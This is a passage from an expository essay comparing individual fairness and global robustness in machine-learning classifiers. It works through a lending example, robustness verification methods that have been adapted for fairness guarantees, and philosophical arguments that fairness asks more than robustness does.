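For a fixed x, finding the worst x′ is a local problem, the same one an attacker faces with a single photograph. The problem becomes global when x ranges over all possible people. If we replace d with a plain distance, the same quantity measures how far a model is from global robustness.

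The local version is less suitable for fairness than for photographs because it guarantees nothing for the next applicant and takes the answer at the given input as the standard for its neighbours. Such a standard makes sense for a photograph that somebody has labelled as a stop sign. But neither A nor C has a better claim to set the standard, and whether A's refusal or C's approval counts as the violation depends on which applicant is the reference.

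Only the two decisions together violate a global rule, so nobody has to decide which one is wrong. This suits a complaint about being treated differently from someone similar. Global robustness also avoids that choice, but for a more practical reason: there are too many inputs for anybody to label them all.

Both are therefore 2-safety properties, a class of hyperproperties for which two runs of the model are always enough to prove a violation. Equal approval rates are not in this class, because no two decisions could show that a lender approves women and men at different rates.

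Boetius and Leue use this shared structure by attaching two small auxiliary networks to the model, one to generate the inputs for comparison and one to check the outputs. For robustness, the generator produces an arbitrary input and a second one close to it. For dependency fairness, it produces one copy of an applicant for each value of the sensitive attribute, and all the copies must get the same decision. Even with more than two copies, any two that get different decisions are enough to show a violation.

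But they treat monotonicity in the same way. A lender might require that a higher debt never raise an applicant's score, and showing a violation of that rule also takes two applicants. Two properties are therefore not the same just because both require comparing pairs. Robustness and individual fairness also both limit how much the outputs can differ when the inputs are close, regardless of the direction of the difference.

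### A single tolerance or a limit at every distance

Those who argue for one property do not all use the same formula. Gupta and colleagues use a single tolerance, while Taturyan and colleagues use the Lipschitz condition. This difference does not weaken the case for one property, because both forms have been used for both fairness and robustness. Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness by a Lipschitz condition, while *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) uses a single tolerance. Robustness researchers also use both.

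The second statement in Taturyan and colleagues' proposition relates the forms through a family of tolerance rules, one for every ρ, in which the permitted gap shrinks along with the tolerance. The proof from stability to fairness needs the whole family because it sets ρ separately for each pair of files. A rule with a single tolerance is just one member of the family and doesn't directly limit the gap for pairs that are farther apart.

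It does limit those pairs indirectly, through the inputs in between. Suppose any two inputs within δ of each other get scores within ε. If x and x′ are farther apart, draw a straight line between them and mark points along it that are at most δ apart. The score can change by at most ε from each point to the next, so

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ε · ⌈d(x, x′)/δ⌉,

where the half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of steps. This works if the set of inputs is convex, meaning that every point on the line between two inputs is also an input, and if distances along the line add up in the usual way.

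With a tolerance of 0.01 and a permitted gap of 0.05, two applicants who differ by $2,500 are three steps apart, so their scores may differ by up to 0.15. The natural comparison is the Lipschitz condition with L = 0.05/0.01 = 5.

| Difference in income | Distance | Largest gap, Lipschitz with L = 5 | Largest gap, single tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| $1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
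| $2,500 | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.15 |
| $10,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The single tolerance is at most ε (here 0.05) looser than the Lipschitz condition. This hardly matters for applicants who are far apart, but it allows sudden jumps between nearly identical applicants, which the Lipschitz condition forbids.

Fu and colleagues proved a connection in the other direction. If a network violates a single-tolerance rule, then somewhere between the two inputs that violate it, the output must change at a rate greater than ε divided by the width of the set of permitted changes. A network whose output never changes that fast therefore satisfies the rule. Exceeding that rate does not prove a violation, though, because the output may change that fast over such a short distance that the total change stays below ε.

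The argument by steps fails for sex. No applicant is halfway between a woman and a man, so no chain of small steps leads from A to C. A single tolerance of 0.01 on the plain distance therefore doesn't limit how differently the lender treats them. A Lipschitz condition on the plain distance does, since it covers every pair. But the plain distance counts a change of sex as equal to the full range of incomes. To keep the scores of A and C within 0.05, the lender would have to set L at 0.05, and then the difference between an income of nothing and one of $100,000 could also change the score by only 0.05.

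If no small step may change the decision, everyone connected by a chain of small steps must get the same decision. This is why Athavale and colleagues add a confidence threshold, and why Boetius and Leue say a global rule must either allow small changes in scores or treat inputs near the decision boundary separately.

### Which property contains the other

Researchers who agree that the two properties share a formula still disagree about which is the special case. Gupta and colleagues class individual fairness as a kind of global robustness, as do Fu and colleagues. Urban and colleagues call causal fairness, their name for dependency fairness, "a special form of robustness", one that concerns only the sensitive features. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines global fairness first and obtains robustness by leaving the set of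 sensitive attributes empty. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) also treats global robustness as a variant of fairness.

Whether fairness is a case of robustness or the reverse depends largely on what we call the general formula. But the exact wording of a fairness definition can determine whether it reduces to robustness when there are no sensitive attributes. Kresse and colleagues, like Athavale and colleagues, require every sensitive attribute to differ between the two people compared. If there are no sensitive attributes, any pair meets this requirement automatically, and what remains is robustness. Zhao and colleagues require at least one sensitive attribute to differ. Without sensitive attributes, no pair can meet that requirement, so every model would pass. Getting robustness from their definition therefore means deleting the requirement.

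The question with some substance is whether a model that satisfies one rule must also satisfy the other. Take decisions rather than scores, leave out the confidence threshold, and let sex be the only sensitive attribute. Write n and n′ for two sets of other features that are within the tolerances of each other. There are three rules to compare:

- Robustness in the other features: (woman, n) and (woman, n′) get the same decision, and so do (man, n) and (man, n′).
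- Dependency fairness: (woman, n) and (man, n) get the same decision.
- Fairness with tolerances: (woman, n) and (man, n′) get the same decision.

Fairness with tolerances never compares two women directly, but it still implies robustness:

1. (woman, n) and (man, n) differ in sex and match on everything else, so they get the same decision.
2. (man, n) and (woman, n′) differ in sex and are within the tolerances on everything else, so they get the same decision.
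3. Therefore (woman, n) and (woman, n′) get the same decision.

Two men are linked through a woman in the same way. With a tolerance of $1,000 on income, A must get the same decision as C, and C the same as B, so A and B must get the same decision. The argument uses the man's file only as a possible input, so it holds even if no such man has ever applied. Because same-sex pairs are already linked this way, adding them to repair Athavale and colleagues' condition would not make it stricter here.

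The converse is false. A lender that approves every man and refuses every woman is robust in the other features, since no change to income or debt affects any decision, but it violates fairness because it decides by sex alone. If only sex may differ within a pair, neither property implies the other.

| Model | Robustness in the other features | Dependency fairness | Fairness with tolerances |
|---|---|---|---|
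| Approves men, refuses women | Yes | No | No |
| Approves anyone with an income above $40,500 | No | Yes | No |
| Approves everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fairness with tolerances is equivalent to robustness and dependency fairness together. It implies each of them, and the converse also holds. If a model satisfies both, then (woman, n) gets the same decision as (man, n), who gets the same decision as (man, n′), so the model also satisfies fairness with tolerances. Robustness is the engineer's requirement, dependency fairness concerns sex alone, and a model can satisfy either without the other.

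It therefore matters which fairness rule someone means. Benítez-Peña and colleagues define individual fairness by closeness in the non-sensitive features, then describe the version in which only the sensitive attribute changes as a refinement, though it is logically weaker because it drops the robustness requirement. Athavale and colleagues' formula allows tolerances on the other features, but their verbal explanation mentions only people who differ in the sensitive attribute. Kresse and colleagues also allow tolerances in their definition, then set them to zero in their fairness experiments. Passing those experiments shows that a model has dependency fairness, which implies nothing about robustness.

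For scores, a weaker implication holds. Each of the two links in the chain can add a gap of up to ε, so fairness with a gap of ε implies robustness only with a gap of 2ε. Suppose the permitted gap is 0.1 and everyone owes the same. A woman who earns 40 scores 0.4, men who earn 40 or 41 score 0.5, and a woman who earns 41 scores 0.6. Each woman's score is within 0.1 of every man's, but the two women's scores differ by 0.2.

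The Lipschitz condition avoids the doubling because it compares the two women directly. If the fairness distance is the plain distance with sex left out, it is never larger than the plain distance, so the limit it sets is at least as strict for every pair. Any model that is fair with a given L is then robust with the same L. But if the regulator decides that $1,000 of income should count for 0.05 instead of 0.01, the fairness distance between A and B is larger than the plain distance. A model could then be fair without being robust at the same L.

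A rule that compares only people who differ in every sensitive attribute can miss discrimination when there is more than one such attribute. Suppose the attributes are sex and ethnicity, with two ethnic groups. A lender approves women from the first group and men from the second but refuses everyone else. Two people who differ in both attributes always get the same decision, so the lender passes. Yet it refuses a man from the first group and approves a woman from the same group with identical finances. Zhao and colleagues' wording avoids this problem because it compares people who differ in at least one sensitive attribute. Athavale and colleagues also avoided it by testing one sensitive attribute at a time.

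The confidence threshold is a bigger problem for the implication. Suppose the rule applies only if the model is more than 80% confident about at least one of the two applicants, and that four people have the same debt.

| Applicant | Score | Decision | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman earning 40 | 0.9 | approve | 90% |
| Man earning 40 | 0.6 | approve | 60% |
| Man earning 41 | 0.6 | approve | 60% |
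| Woman earning 41 | 0.4 | refuse | 60% |

The woman earning 40 gets the same decision as both men, as fairness requires. The woman earning 41 gets a different decision from both men, but the rule exempts those pairs because the model is not confident about any of the three people. The model is therefore fair. It is not robust, because it confidently approves the first woman and refuses the second, who earns $1,000 more. Without the exemption, fairness would require both women to get the same decision as the men, and therefore the same decision as each other. So under the definition that Athavale and colleagues wrote to unify the two properties, neither property implies the other.

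## Robustness methods that have been used to guarantee fairness

If global robustness and individual fairness differ only in the distance they use, a tool built to guarantee robustness should also guarantee fairness when given a different distance. Researchers have been trying this since 2020. The tools transferred, but most needed other changes besides the new distance.

### Averaging over noise

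Randomized smoothing is a defence against adversarial examples. The engineer runs a classifier on many copies of a photograph, each with random noise added, and counts the answers. If an attacker makes a small change to the photograph, the collection of noisy copies barely changes, so the counts barely change either.

Yeom and Fredrikson (2020), in *Individual Fairness Revisited*, applied the same procedure to people. For an applicant with file x, the smoothed model adds random noise t, runs the original classifier h on the result, and reports

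s(x) = the probability that h(x + t) is an approval.

They let the fairness distance d determine the noise. In the Laplace version, named after a probability distribution with a sharp peak, the density of the noise at t is proportional to

exp(−2 · d(0, t)),

so the farther a piece of noise would move a file, the rarer it is. They proved that for any original classifier h,

|s(x) − s(x′)| ≤ d(x, x′) for all x and x′.

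This is Dwork and colleagues' rule for a yes-or-no decision. The theorem covers a broad family of distances that weight each feature.

1. Replacing x with x′ has the same effect as shifting the noise by x′ − x. By the triangle inequality, the shift changes any noise value's distance from zero by at most d(x, x′). It therefore changes the density by a factor of at most c = exp(2 · d(x, x′)).
2. The chance of approval adds up these densities over all the noisy files that h approves, so it also changes by a factor of at most c. The same is true of the chance of refusal.
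3. Two chances of approval that obey both limits can differ by at most (c − 1)/(c + 1). In the extreme case, one is 1/(c + 1) and the other is c/(c + 1).
4. For every c ≥ 1, (c − 1)/(c + 1) is at most half the natural logarithm of c, which is d(x, x′).

The proof doesn't depend on how h works, so the guarantee holds for a network of any size. The drawback is that the noise can be large. Suppose income is the only feature and the distance between an income of nothing and one of $100,000 is 1. The noise then averages $50,000 in size. If a regulator counts a $1,000 difference as a distance of 0.05 instead of 0.01, the average falls to $10,000. Stricter rules need more noise, which blurs the differences that make predictions accurate.

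The noise on a feature gets wider as the feature's weight shrinks, so giving sex a weight of 0 would require infinitely wide noise, and the formula would no longer define a probability distribution. A lender can avoid this by running every noisy file once as a woman's and once as a man's and averaging the results, which gives A and C the same chance of approval.

The original defence certifies that the answer at a given input will stay the same under any change to that input up to a certain size, which varies from input to input. Fairness needs the same limit for every pair of people, so Yeom and Fredrikson had to prove a new theorem.

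The guarantee covers only the probabilities, and a cutoff at 50% would break it. To keep the guarantee, the lender has to decide by lottery with those probabilities, or use them to set something that can vary gradually, such as an interest rate.

In practice, nobody can compute s(x) exactly, so Yeom and Fredrikson estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of each file. For any given pair of people, the chance that the gap exceeds the limit by more than 0.01 is then at most about 1 in 5,500.

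They tested the method on four datasets with Gaussian and Laplace noise. Gaussian noise has fewer extreme values and preserved accuracy better. With it, the smoothed networks roughly matched or beat logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features. This was easy on three of the datasets, where the unsmoothed network was already within 1.5 percentage points of logistic regression. The fourth was a better test, because the unsmoothed network was 96.6% accurate and logistic regression 82.2%. Under two of the three distances, smoothing lowered the network's accuracy on that dataset by at most 0.2 points.

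These losses are small partly because Yeom and Fredrikson took the distance's weights from a logistic regression trained on the same data, so the rule allowed larger differences in treatment on the features that best predicted the outcome. A regulator who wanted the model to ignore one of those features would probably have to accept a larger loss. Yeom and Fredrikson also prove that every model satisfies the rule under some distance, so the value of the guarantee depends on the choice of distance.

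### Moving similar people closer together

Also in 2020, *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations*, by Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, showed how to use ordinary local robustness certificates for fairness. The method divides the work among a regulator, a data producer and a data consumer, such as a lender. The regulator writes a rule for which people count as similar. For example, the rule might require that two people match on every categorical feature except race and differ by at most a small amount on each numerical feature. The rest of the method has three steps.

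1. The producer trains an encoder, a network that turns each person's file into a new list of numbers. During training, a search looks for similar people whose lists are far apart, and the training then adjusts the encoder to bring them closer.
2. For an applicant whose list is z, the producer computes a radius, the farthest that any similar person's list can be from z. A solver finds it by mixed-integer linear programming, a kind of optimisation in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers.
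3. The lender proves that its classifier gives the same decision to every list within that radius of z.

The last step is a standard local robustness proof. Everybody similar to the applicant has a list within the radius, so they all get the applicant's decision. The lender doesn't need to know the regulator's rule or see the original file. The method can fail to certify an applicant the model treats fairly, because the radius also covers lists that no similar person has.

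Ruoss and colleagues compared models trained with their method to the same kind of model trained without the fairness requirement. These are some of their results for a rule that combined categories with small numerical differences.

| Dataset | Certified test cases, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Adult (predicting income from census data) | 47.5% to 97.6% | 83.3% to 81.3% |
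| German (credit risk) | 68.0% to 95.5% | 76.0% to 70.0% |
| Health (insurance claims) | 24.7% to 97.3% | 80.7% to 80.7% |
| Law School | 11.6% to 28.9% | 84.4% to 84.5% |

Certifying one person took between 0.02 and 1.23 seconds on average, depending on the dataset. But each certificate covers only that person and people similar to them.

### Running two copies side by side

Khedr and Shoukry wanted a guarantee for every possible applicant, which a local robustness checker can't provide directly. So they built a larger network, called a product network, that such a checker could handle.

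1. They place two copies of the network side by side with no connections between them. One copy processes x and the other processes x′.
2. They add a final layer that computes |h(x) − h(x′)|, which is 0 if the two decisions match and 1 if they differ.
3. They ask an existing verification program whether any pair of similar people makes the final output 1.

The product network takes the pair (x, x′) as a single input, so a question about two runs of the original network becomes a question about one run of the product network. When it receives the files of A and C together, it outputs 1, which shows that the lender's model is unfair.

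Khedr and Shoukry adapted the idea of using two copies of a network from software verification, where researchers combine two copies of a program to check requirements on pairs of runs. In 2017, Katz and colleagues had already used two copies of a network to check global robustness. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes duplication as a way to turn verifying individual fairness into an ordinary network-verification problem.

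Khedr and Shoukry also measured how misleading a local check can be. On the Adult data, with a tolerance of 0.05, they certified local fairness at 81.42% but global fairness at only 6.40%. The two figures measure different things, since the local check covers inputs near the training examples, while the global figure is the share of regions of the input space without a violation. Each region is one combination of categories such as occupation and marital status, and some combinations may be very rare.

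The global figures also follow an odd trend, reaching 66.35% at a tolerance of 0.1. A wider tolerance is a stricter rule, so a single, fully checked network could not score higher under it. Comparing local and global fairness at each tolerance is more useful than looking at the trend across tolerances.

Khedr and Shoukry then used the product network in training, by adding a penalty based on an upper bound for the largest gap between two people's scores. As they write it, the bound covers every pair of people, similar or not, so the penalty can reach zero only if everyone gets the same score. Because a network can look fair by giving nearly everyone the same decision, they also reported how often each network made a positive prediction.

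On Adult, the training raised certified global fairness from 6.40% to 100%, while accuracy fell from 84.55% to 82.34% and the share of positive predictions from 20.8% to 17.4%. The losses were much larger on Law School. Certified fairness rose from 6.87% to 51.87%, but accuracy fell from 87.60% to 79.92% and the share of positive predictions from 21.51% to 9.10%. Part of that gain in fairness may come from refusing more people.

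### Computing the largest gap

Benussi and colleagues measure how unfair a network could be, rather than only whether it passes. Like Doherty and colleagues, they use the largest gap in score between any two people within the tolerance of each other. A regulator can compare that gap with the one it is willing to permit. They compute it with mixed-integer linear programming, as Ruoss and colleagues do, but they fix neither person in the pair.

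1. Many networks contain neurons whose output is a curved function of their input, which a linear program can't represent. The method encloses each curve between an upper and a lower boundary made of straight segments. More segments give a tighter fit.
2. It writes linear constraints for two copies of the network and for the fairness distance between their inputs.
3. A solver searches for the pair with the largest gap. If the engineer stops it early, it still returns a number that the gap cannot exceed.

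Robustness researchers had used similar programs, but Benussi and colleagues list several differences. For fairness, both inputs can vary, and the straight segments have to enclose each curve over the whole input space instead of near one photograph. A fairness checker that limits gaps in probability also has to include the network's last step, which converts a raw output into a probability, because equal changes in the raw output can change the probability by very different amounts. Raising the raw output from 0 to 1 raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.73, but raising it from 3 to 4 only raises the probability from 0.95 to 0.98. A robustness checker can skip the conversion to a probability if it only checks which decision the network makes.

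Withholding sensitive features such as sex or race during training did not make the networks individually fair. When the method was applied to these networks at a tolerance of 0.25, the bound on the gap exceeded 0.5 for every network, which is enough to separate a confident approval from a refusal.

The bound usually shrank as they added layers, even though they say larger networks are generally more vulnerable to adversarial attacks. They suggest that a deeper network may depend less on the exact value of any one feature. This contrast is only suggestive, because it compares their fairness results with other researchers' work on robustness.

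Benussi and colleagues also built the solver into training. For each training example, the solver finds the similar input whose score differs most, and training then reduces that difference. The resulting networks had guaranteed gaps orders of magnitude smaller than those from SenSR, a leading fairness method at the time. Both methods slightly improved balanced accuracy, which gives each outcome equal weight, over networks that simply left out sensitive features. Training took about three hours on average.

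### Certified training and the limits of scale

The figures from 2020 to 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, but the obstacle that kept the networks small remains. *Fairify* explains it for networks built from the most common kind of neuron, which outputs either zero or its input. A solver may have to consider both cases for every neuron, which makes 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons, or more than 10³⁰ for 100 neurons.

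*Fairify* reduces the work of verification by dividing the input space into regions and removing neurons that are never active within a region. Proving that a trained network is fair everywhere is still difficult. According to *Correct-By-Construction*, *Fairify* proved none of the 25 networks in its own tests fair, finding violations in 19 and leaving six undecided.

In *Correct-By-Construction*, Zhang and Sun avoid checking the finished network. Their method tries to start with a fair network and keep it fair.

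1. They give a new network tiny random weights, so that it hardly uses any feature, and verify with *Fairify* that it is fair. This took between 2 and 38 minutes on their six datasets.
2. During training, they sometimes replace a person's recorded sensitive attribute with a different value. They choose how often to do this so that, on average, the updates don't make the network favour any value.

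The replacement technique is called randomised response, and survey researchers use it to let people answer embarrassing questions without revealing themselves.

With Zhang and Sun's method, changing the sensitive attribute never changed a decision on the test data, for any of the nine combinations of dataset and attribute they tried. Accuracy averaged about 0.7 percentage points below ordinary training. In the same comparison, Benussi and colleagues' training lowered accuracy by about 5.6 points. On census data, Zhang and Sun's method took 122 seconds, 2% longer than ordinary training, while Ruoss and colleagues' method took 497 seconds. Zhang and Sun also trained a network with about 8.4 million parameters (adjustable numbers).

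The method is much faster and handles much larger networks, but it guarantees only dependency fairness. This is a narrower property, which a lender could get for a network of any size by leaving out the sensitive attribute.

The proof is also weaker than a solver's. It shows that each update is expected to preserve fairness, and it treats the network as linear over a small step, so small errors could build up over thousands of updates. Zhang and Sun checked the finished networks only on test data, although they call them certified.

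*SMiLE* (Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi, 2025) gets a stronger global guarantee by forcing the output of a network's complicated inner part to stay between two simple functions, a floor and a ceiling. Only these functions and the final layer then need to be verified, because the inner part's output can't leave those bounds. None of the networks in the experiments had any violations.

*SMiLE* is the clearest case of one tool being used for both properties. Switching from global robustness to dependency fairness requires changing only the permitted differences between inputs and between outputs. To test robustness, Francobaldi and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten zeros. At a tolerance of 0.1, these networks averaged 95.87% accuracy, against 99.60% for an ordinary network. On all three datasets used to test fairness between races, their networks were more accurate than those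 trained with CertiFair, and they were generally at least as fair.

Some of the permitted gaps, though, were so large that a network could have no violations and still discriminate heavily. The limits applied to the change in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of yes and no. On the Law School data, the limit was between 1 and 5. A limit of 5 would let race alone move a prediction from 8% to 92%, and even a limit of 1 would allow a move from 38% to 62%.

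Other recent methods are still local to particular people. In *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026) correct a network after training using interval bound propagation, a robustness technique that takes a range of values for each input and computes the range of values each neuron could produce.

For each of 100 training examples, one method computes ranges that cover everyone similar to that person and adjusts the network to narrow those ranges. A solver then changes the last layer so that everyone in each group of similar people gets the same decision.

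The proof that the repair works covers only those 100 groups, and the evidence for everyone else comes from tests. Across the full datasets, the share of people whose decision depended on a sensitive attribute fell from 10.56% to 0.43% on average. The repair took 18 seconds and lowered accuracy by 2.27 points.

*NNV3* (2026), a program for verifying neural networks, certifies fairness for one person at a time. On the Adult dataset, it proved for 87% to 89% of the people tested that changing only the sensitive attribute would not change the decision. Each check took less than a second. The share of people certified fell as the other features were allowed to vary more.

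The largest networks have the weakest or narrowest guarantees.

| Method | Networks in the experiments | What the guarantee covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues | Mostly one hidden layer of 20 neurons, then logistic regression, with some tests on larger networks | One person at a time |
| Khedr and Shoukry | Two hidden layers of 20 or 30 neurons | Every similar pair in a verified region |
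| Benussi and colleagues | Mostly one to four layers of 8 to 64 neurons, with some tests on thousands of neurons | The largest gap in score for any similar pair |
| Yeom and Fredrikson | Two hidden layers of 128 neurons | Every pair, but only for probabilities |
| *Correct-By-Construction* | Up to 8.4 million parameters | Changes to the sensitive attribute, in expectation |

Smoothing can in principle be applied to a network of any size, since its theorem holds for any classifier. But at 100,000 runs per applicant, a large network would require a lot of computation. Lenders willing to give up a guarantee for every possible pair of applicants can also monitor decisions as they are made, or seek a guarantee about a range of populations.

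### What a shared tool shows

All of these methods had to be adapted to guarantee fairness, mostly so that they would cover every input. Yeom and Fredrikson needed a limit that was the same everywhere, and Benussi and colleagues had to let both inputs vary. An engineer who wanted global robustness for photographs would have to make the same changes, so they don't count against the view that global robustness and individual fairness are one property. They are evidence only that fairness differs from local robustness, which nobody in this debate denies.

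The changes made specifically for fairness concerned the distance. The formula for the smoothing noise doesn't work when the distance gives sex a weight of 0, and Ruoss and colleagues had to train an encoder to turn a rule about people into an ordinary distance between lists of numbers. This is what one would expect if global robustness and individual fairness were one property with a changeable distance.

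Still, the fact that the same methods can guarantee both global robustness and individual fairness is only weak evidence that they are one property. *SMiLE* can also enforce monotonicity, which is neither robustness nor fairness. The third step of the smoothing proof comes from research on differential privacy, which protects personal data by adding noise, but this doesn't make individual fairness a kind of privacy.

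The tools work on the formula, so their success confirms that robustness and fairness share the same formula. It shows little about why people want the formula to hold. In one of Yeom and Fredrikson's datasets, each input is one second of recorded electrical activity in a person's brain, and the model predicts whether the person is having a seizure. Their theorem guarantees that similar recordings get similar probabilities, which they call individual fairness. But a doctor would want this guarantee for the same reason that an engineer wants a model to read a stop sign consistently.

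A certificate can also be mathematically sound when the similarity rule behind it is biased, because the solver does not check the rule for bias. Ruoss and colleagues point out that even a careful regulator may build a bias into the rule without noticing.

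## The case against: what fairness asks that robustness does not

Unlike a photograph given to a classifier, an applicant may have a complaint if a lender's model treats her differently from someone similar. Some researchers think individual fairness has to account for this difference, which would make it a separate property from global robustness. Others argue more broadly that the formula the two properties share does not describe fairness at all.

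### Finding the person with the complaint

*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) examines what distinguishes individual fairness from other things people want from a model, such as accuracy. It starts with a university that rejects an applicant, who then graduates with distinction from a similar one. This suggests that the first university misjudged the applicant, but it's weak evidence of unfairness. The applicant would have a better case if the first university had admitted a friend from the same school with lower grades and test scores.

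They therefore require any judgment of unfairness to rest on a comparison between people. If A were the only possible applicant, refusing her could be a mistake, but by their definition it could not be unfair. Accuracy does not meet this requirement, because one wrong decision makes a model less accurate regardless of how it treats anyone else.

They also require that, whenever a model is unfair, some fixed number of people is enough to prove it, however the model treats everybody else. With the fairness distance, which ignores sex, A and C are enough. They have the same income and debt, but the lender refused her and approved him, and no fact about other applicants can change that. Equal approval rates do not meet this requirement. The lender approves one of the two women and the only man. If a second man applies and the lender refuses him, both rates become 50%, although nothing has changed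 for A, B or C.

The shared formula meets both requirements, because a violation can always be proved with two decisions but never with one. Ben-David and colleagues apply their framework only to fairness, but global robustness meets the same requirements, so the framework so far supports the view that the two are one property.

The formula fails the remaining requirement, which is that a fairness rule must identify the people whom the model mistreated. They cannot be everyone in the evidence, because a person can only be worse off than somebody who is better off. But the formula is symmetric:

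|f(A) − f(C)| = |f(C) − f(A)|.

If A and C swapped scores, the violation would still be 0.07, but C would have the complaint instead of A. Ben-David and colleagues point out that plaintiffs in court have to show that they themselves were harmed, and a difference between two decisions does not establish that alone.

The simple repair is for the lender to rank approval above refusal and count whoever in the pair got the worse result as the one the model mistreated. This makes little sense for road signs, because a stop sign is no better off with one label than another. An engineer who finds two conflicting labels wants to know which one is wrong, so she needs to know what the sign actually is.

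Adding the ranking does not change which models pass, though, because a model violates the formula on exactly the same pairs with or without it. The ranking matters only once somebody has found a violation and wants to act on it.

They might want to check whether the model mistreats one group more than another. Ben-David and colleagues prove that no measure of this can work without identifying the victims. Imagine two equally large groups and a single violation, between one member of each. If the rule shows only that the two people conflict, they are interchangeable, so any measure built on the violation gives both groups the same figure. The conflict between A and C would then count equally against the lender's treatment of men and of women.

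Another is to repair the model. Suppose 100 applicants are all similar to one another, and the lender approves one and refuses 99. The quickest way to satisfy the formula is to refuse the approved applicant too. By Ben-David and colleagues' count, the number of mistreated people falls from 99 to zero, but the change helps nobody and takes a loan away from one person. They acknowledge that the original model was better for welfare. So identifying the victims does not guarantee a good repair, although the ranking at least lets us see that nobody gained.

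### Fairness rules that no distance can express

Ben-David and colleagues' framework also covers rules that are not versions of the shared formula. One of them, which other researchers call meritocratic fairness, forbids favouring a less qualified person over a more qualified one. If income is a qualification, this rule forbids scoring B below C, but the formula allows C to outscore B by up to 0.01, the fairness distance between them. Changing the distance cannot prevent this without also preventing B from outscoring C, because the formula limits the gap between two scores regardless of which is higher.

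Another is a rule that Ben-David and colleagues propose themselves, for cases where each feature counts consistently for or against an applicant. It requires approving anyone whose features lie between those of approved people. Suppose three applicants have equal debts and incomes of 40, 45 and 50, and the lender refuses only the middle one. That person clearly has a complaint, but proving it requires comparing all three. Approving the applicant earning 40 and refusing the one earning 45 might be reasonable if lower incomes were better for some reason, and refusing 45 and approving 50 is what any ordinary cutoff would do.

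With more features, the proof may need more people, up to the number of features plus two. The rule still meets all of Ben-David and colleagues' requirements. If it counts as individual fairness, then individual fairness is a family of rules, and the unifiers have shown at most that one of them matches global robustness.

### Complaints with and without a comparison

Basing fairness on comparison means taking a side on a question about justice. In 1974, the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished comparative justice, which depends on what other people get, from noncomparative justice, which does not. Thomas (2012), in *Giving Each Person Her Due*, illustrates comparative justice with a civil servant who decides every welfare claim on its own merits but spends the whole budget on the first thousand claimants, overlooking the claims of everyone else in line.

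Thomas's main example of noncomparative justice is a rescuer who can save either one person or five others. He argues that each of the six has a claim to rescue that does not depend on how many others are in danger. The rescuer cannot meet every claim, but the unmet claims remain. In Feinberg's words, "no new data can upset our judgement about what is his due".

Older definitions of justice include both ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice* starts from a Roman legal code that defined justice as the constant will "to render to each his due". What a person is due may not depend on anyone else, while constancy requires applying the same rules to relevantly similar cases.

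A could complain that C got a loan with the same finances, or that A's finances are good enough for a loan regardless of what happened to C. The formula covers only the first complaint, and the lender could satisfy the formula by taking back C's loan. Ben-David and colleagues accept this limit. They deliberately use "fairness" in a narrow sense and say a model that passes a formal test may still not be fair in a broader sense.

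### Judging each applicant alone

Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that individual fairness, despite its name, is different from individual justice, the ideal of assessing each person on their own qualities and circumstances, without generalising from similar people who came before. German lawyers call this ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case. Aristotle, to whom people attribute "treat like cases alike", also thought that general terms could not settle every question about human behaviour.

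A model cannot offer individual justice, because it gives the same score to everyone with the same file. The lender's model gives A, a woman with an income of 40 and a debt of 10, the same score as any other woman with those figures. Binns concludes that individually fair models are individually unjust. He also describes individual fairness as a kind of group fairness, in which each group is made up of people with the same feature values.

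The two ideals can require opposite decisions. Suppose another woman, D, has the same file as A. A loan officer talks to both and learns that A's income was low only because she took parental leave, and that D's employer is about to close. If the officer judges each woman on her merits, A gets a loan and D does not. But their files are at distance 0, so the formula requires the same decision for both. The officer could add the new facts to the files, but the next two applicants might differ in some way that the form does not record.

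Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, rejects Binns's claim that the two are incompatible. If the files are detailed enough to tell everyone apart, and the regulator sets the distance between any two people at 1, the formula allows the lender to decide every case separately. But it then also allows the lender to refuse A on a whim.

Engineers also have reason to pay attention to small details, since a tiny spot on an X-ray may be a tumour, but their reason is accuracy. Binns quotes an American legal opinion that bases individual assessment on respect for each person's unique personality, and this kind of respect does not apply to X-rays.

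### Testing for the wrong fault

*fAux* treats robustness and fairness tests as searches for different faults and gives a practical reason to keep them apart. A test based on distance may respond to any sensitivity, not just sensitivity to protected attributes. If a small increase in debt sharply lowers an applicant's score, the test may flag the model even when debt should affect the score that much.

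The experiments in *fAux* show how much this can matter. They used eight artificial datasets with known amounts of bias and measured how well various tests identified cases where a model was unfair. The measure was average precision, which is 1 if a test ranks every unfair case above every fair one.

| Test | Average precision across the eight datasets |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity to any small change, standard distance | 0.29 to 0.47 |
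| The same, with features weighted by how well they predict the protected attribute | 0.40 to 0.71 |
| *fAux*, with a correction for differences in scale | 0.82 to 1.00 |

The first test is essentially a local robustness test, and it was poor at finding discrimination. *fAux* did better by checking whether the changes that alter a prediction also make a person look like a member of a different group.

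A unifier would not be surprised by these results. The second test differs from the first only in how it measures distance between people, and it did better on every dataset. *fAux* does not use such a distance, but it resembles a test whose distance measure ignores every change except those related to the protected attribute. The experiments are good evidence against using an unaltered robustness test to look for unfairness, but unifiers do not recommend doing that.

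### Satisfying the formula and treating people badly

The broader criticism is that a model can satisfy the formula and still be unfair, even with an excellent choice of distance. Fleisher imagines a system that advises a college to reject every applicant. It treats similar people similarly because it treats everybody the same, but applicants who could have succeeded at the college have good reason to complain. His other main case is a system that raises everyone's risk score by the same amount for no reason.

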